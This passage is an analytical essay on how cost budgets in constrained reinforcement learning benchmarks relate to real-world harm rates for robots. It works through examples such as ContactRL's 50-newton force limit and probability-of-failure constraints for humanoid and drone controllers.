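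Suppose we tolerate one harm per million hours of operation, an episode lasts 20 seconds, and each unsafe step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harming someone. The budget is

d = 0.000001 × (20 / 3,600) / 0.001 ≈ 0.0000056

If one unsafe step in 1,000 causes harm, a target of one harm per million hours allows one unsafe step every 1,000 hours. With 20-second episodes, that is one unsafe step in 180,000 episodes. A robot that used a budget of 25 unsafe steps per episode would cause about 4.5 harms per hour, or 4.5 million times the target.

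We can also start from a given budget and calculate how harmless an unsafe step must be to meet the same target.

| Probability that an unsafe step causes harm | Budget per 20-second episode | Average time between unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0000056 | 1,000 hours |
| 1 in a million | 0.0056 | 1 hour |
| 1 in a billion | 5.6 | 3.6 seconds |
| About 2 in 10 billion | 25 | 0.8 seconds |

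Even if we tolerated one harm per 1,000 hours, a target a thousand times looser, a budget of 25 would require a probability of at most about 2 in 10 million.

The budget is only as reliable as these inputs, which are all assumptions. The first input, the harm rate, would be particularly easy to get wrong by copying a failure rate from a standard for safety functions. Not every failure causes harm, since a gate sensor can fail when nobody is near the robot. If one failure in 100 leads to harm, a failure rate of one per million hours corresponds to one harm per 100 million hours. Using the failure rate in the formula would then make the budget 100 times too large.

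The probability of harm per unit of cost is the hardest input to estimate. One unit may cover different lengths of time for two robots in the same benchmark. In CRAX, a control step lasts 0.008 seconds for the point robot and 0.05 seconds for the Ant, so each unsafe step with the Ant exposes someone for about six times as long. Unsafe steps also tend to come in runs. If a robot presses against someone for 25 steps, the injury may depend almost entirely on the first impact, while 25 separate impacts give 25 chances of injury.

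The formula also assumes that every unit of cost is equally dangerous. When one signal combines touching a vase with hitting a person, the probability of harm depends on the proportion of each, which training can change without changing the total cost. A better signal would record the expected harm of each step, perhaps 0.01 for hitting a person and almost nothing for touching a vase. The budget would then be the tolerable expected harm per episode.

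*OopsieVerse* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, moves in this direction by simulating damage. It subtracted a damage penalty from the reward, and a policy trained from scratch to place a plate completed the task safely more than 80 percent of the time. This approach needs no budget. The same damage signal could be the cost in a constrained problem, but someone would still have to decide how much damage is acceptable.

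A budget of 0.0000056 would be almost impossible to enforce through training, because once the robot was close to meeting it, a batch of 30 episodes would hardly ever contain an unsafe step. A designer would probably instead make the robot lighter, slower or softer, so that each unsafe step was less likely to cause harm. If only one unsafe step in a billion hurt anyone, the budget would rise to 5.6. A budget of 25 could therefore be defended on grounds of risk, but only by showing that the unsafe steps are very nearly harmless.

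### A robot that takes objects from people's hands

In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to pick up small objects, such as screws, from a person's open palm. The gripper will often touch the hand, so a budget of zero contacts would make little sense. They instead set a contact force limit of 50 newtons, taken from earlier research, and expect contact above that limit to cause discomfort.

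The robot learns from this part of the reward that gentler contact is better, but not that 50 newtons is a limit. The formula has one expression for forces up to 50 newtons and another for higher forces, but both simplify to 50 minus the force, so an extra newton reduces the reward by the same amount at 9 newtons as at 51. The 50 only adds a constant bonus for making contact, on top of a separate bonus of 500 for reaching the object.

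The limit matters more in the evaluation. When Mulkana and colleagues rewarded the simulated robot only for reaching the hand, it exceeded 50 newtons in 52 percent of episodes. Adding the force term reduced that share to 13 percent, and further terms for smoother and slower approaches reduced it to 0.2 percent.

For the physical arm, they added a shield that caps the kinetic energy of the gripper at 0.30 joules. With their figure of 0.93 kilograms for the moving mass, this limits the gripper's speed to about 0.8 metres per second. They chose the cap empirically, guided by safe force limits, and argue that it keeps the force below 50 newtons regardless of how stiff the hand is. But under the spring formula, the force depends on stiffness. If a hand is pinned against a table and absorbs all 0.30 joules, the force stays below 50 newtons only if the spring constant is below about 4,200 newtons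 per metre. A hand ten times as stiff would experience about 158 newtons.

The measured forces are more reassuring. Twelve people took part in 360 handovers, with five objects in two positions. The force never reached 10 newtons, a fifth of the limit, and it stayed below 7 newtons in 95 percent of the handovers. That margin is better evidence than the absence of violations alone. But the participants had been told to act cautiously, and some adjusted their hands to help the gripper, so the forces might be higher with people who were distracted or in a hurry.

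This limit is based on human contact, but it defines a violation, which the shield is supposed to prevent every time, rather than a budget for an episode. Mulkana and colleagues compared their method, ContactRL, with CPO and with soft actor-critic plus a multiplier. Both of those methods need a budget, but the paper doesn't state what it was. CPO completed 33 percent of the simulated tasks and the multiplier method 56 percent, compared with 87 percent for ContactRL. A different budget might have changed those results considerably.

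### Starting from a probability of failure

A researcher can also set a maximum acceptable probability of failure for the robot and derive a cost limit from it. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the general form, in which the probability of a crash must be at most δ, "a small acceptable risk level". Its other examples include critical illness in intensive care and bankruptcy in finance.

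*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows how to turn δ into an ordinary limit on average cost. For an episode of N steps, the average share of safe steps must be at least 1 − δ/N. This is the same as requiring the expected number of unsafe steps to be at most δ. It works because

probability of at least one unsafe step ≤ expected number of unsafe steps

If the acceptable probability of failure, δ, is 0.01, the budget is 0.01 unsafe steps per episode. A budget of 25 is 2,500 times as large and does not limit the probability of failure, because the resulting upper bound of 25 is greater than 1. A robot could meet that budget while entering a hazard zone in every episode.

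The conversion is cautious because the designer can't know in advance how long failures will last. If every failure lasted 100 steps, a 1 percent failure rate would produce an average of one unsafe step per episode, so a budget of 1 would be strict enough. But if each failure lasted only one step, a policy could fail in every episode and still meet that budget.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used this conversion to train controllers for a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. They first tried constraining the probability of failure directly, but learning tended to stall, possibly because the signal was sparse. They therefore gave each unsafe step a cost of 1 − δ/N and each safe step a cost of about −δ/N, and required the expected total to be at most zero. Safe steps further from the boundary had a slightly lower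 cost, to encourage the robot to keep its distance.

In simulation, their method produced substantially fewer violations than plain PPO in humanoid walking and reached a similar final reward. It also kept the drone's violation rate low throughout training. They then ran the learned policies on the physical robots without further training. In the squatting task, PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well as their method when the penalty was well chosen, but they found no clear way to choose it beforehand. This supports the case for limits over penalties, since people can at least discuss before training whether a 1 percent chance of failure is acceptable.

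Discounting worked better in practice, but it weakens the link between δ and the actual failure rate. With a discount factor γ below 1, late violations count for less, and the upper bound on the failure probability rises from δ to δ multiplied by the average of 1, 1/γ, 1/γ² and so on, over the steps of the episode. If γ is 0.99, this factor is about 30 for the humanoid's 500-step episodes and about 2,300 for the drone's 1,000-step episodes. A δ of 0.01 would then guarantee a failure probability of at most 30 percent for the humanoid and would guarantee nothing for the drone. Mestres and colleagues show that tightening the constraint by the same factor restores the original guarantee.

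Estimating the cost accurately enough is another difficulty. Their bound on safety during training requires at least

2B² × ln(4 / error probability) / ε²

episodes per update, where B is the largest possible value of the estimate and ε is the permitted error. If an episode can have 500 unsafe steps, ε is 0.01 and the error probability is 5 percent, this comes to about 22 billion episodes. For an estimate of the failure probability itself, B is at most 1 and the same formula gives about 88,000. These are sufficient numbers and not necessary ones, and Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't meet the bound. They also say that the robots were safer in practice than the guarantees imply.

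A derivation like this shows what follows from δ, but it works for any δ between 0 and 1, so choosing one still requires a view about harm. "Failure" in these experiments often means something fairly mild. The walking humanoid fails if its base drops below 0.67 metres or if it leans too far, and the drone fails if it comes within 10 centimetres of an obstacle. With 10-second episodes, a δ of 0.01 would allow 3.6 failures per hour, which might be fine for a drone that passes close to a wall. But if one failure in 100 hurt somebody, limiting harm to one case per million hours would require a δ of about 0.0000003.

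Other papers also start from a frequency or a probability. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) limits how often a robot may act dangerously, which it calls a "real-world safety-oriented constraint", and converts a limit of 0.1 into a discounted budget of 10. The conversion is correct if violations are spread evenly over time, but a robot that acts dangerously one time in ten would be alarming in most real settings. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) limits the probability of failure to a chosen threshold and shows that a stricter threshold slows learning in its theoretical bound. This gives researchers a reason to loosen the threshold regardless of how much harm a failure would do.

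### Are benchmark costs meant to measure risk?

Someone who uses a budget of 25 could reasonably reply that it was never meant to estimate acceptable risk. Ray and colleagues describe the objects in Safety Gym as "inspired by (though not exact simulations of)" practical safety problems. No one can be hurt in the simulated hazard zones, so the probability of harm per unsafe step is zero and the harm formula doesn't apply. Researchers use the budget only to test whether an algorithm can earn reward while holding a second quantity near a chosen value. Similarly, an engineer can test whether a cruise control holds 60 kilometres per hour without showing that 60 is a safe speed for any particular road.

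I think this reply is right about most comparisons between algorithms. It also explains how Ray and colleagues can treat cost as proportional to risk without saying how much risk a unit represents. If two robots do the same task and one has half the cost of the other, proportionality is enough to conclude that the one with the lower cost is safer. Whether either is safe enough depends on the probability of harm per unit, which a benchmark doesn't need to include.

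When the cost represents particular events in a setting where people might use the robot, the budget is at least partly a statement about how often those events are allowed to happen. SafeVLA's simulated robot, for example, incurs cost for touching a stove or knocking a knife off a table, and SafeDojo's physical arm can hit a box. Researchers also make a claim about the level of risk when they describe a budget as strict enough for safety-critical use, as Zheng and colleagues did with their limits of 10 and 5.

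A budget of 25 is a problem even if the benchmark is used only to test algorithms. People study these algorithms partly because they hope to use them where failures matter, and the harm calculation suggests that such uses may need budgets millions of times smaller. Wagner and colleagues found that algorithms can behave quite differently with a limit of zero, so an algorithm's rank at a budget of 25 may be a poor guide to how it would perform with a budget near zero.
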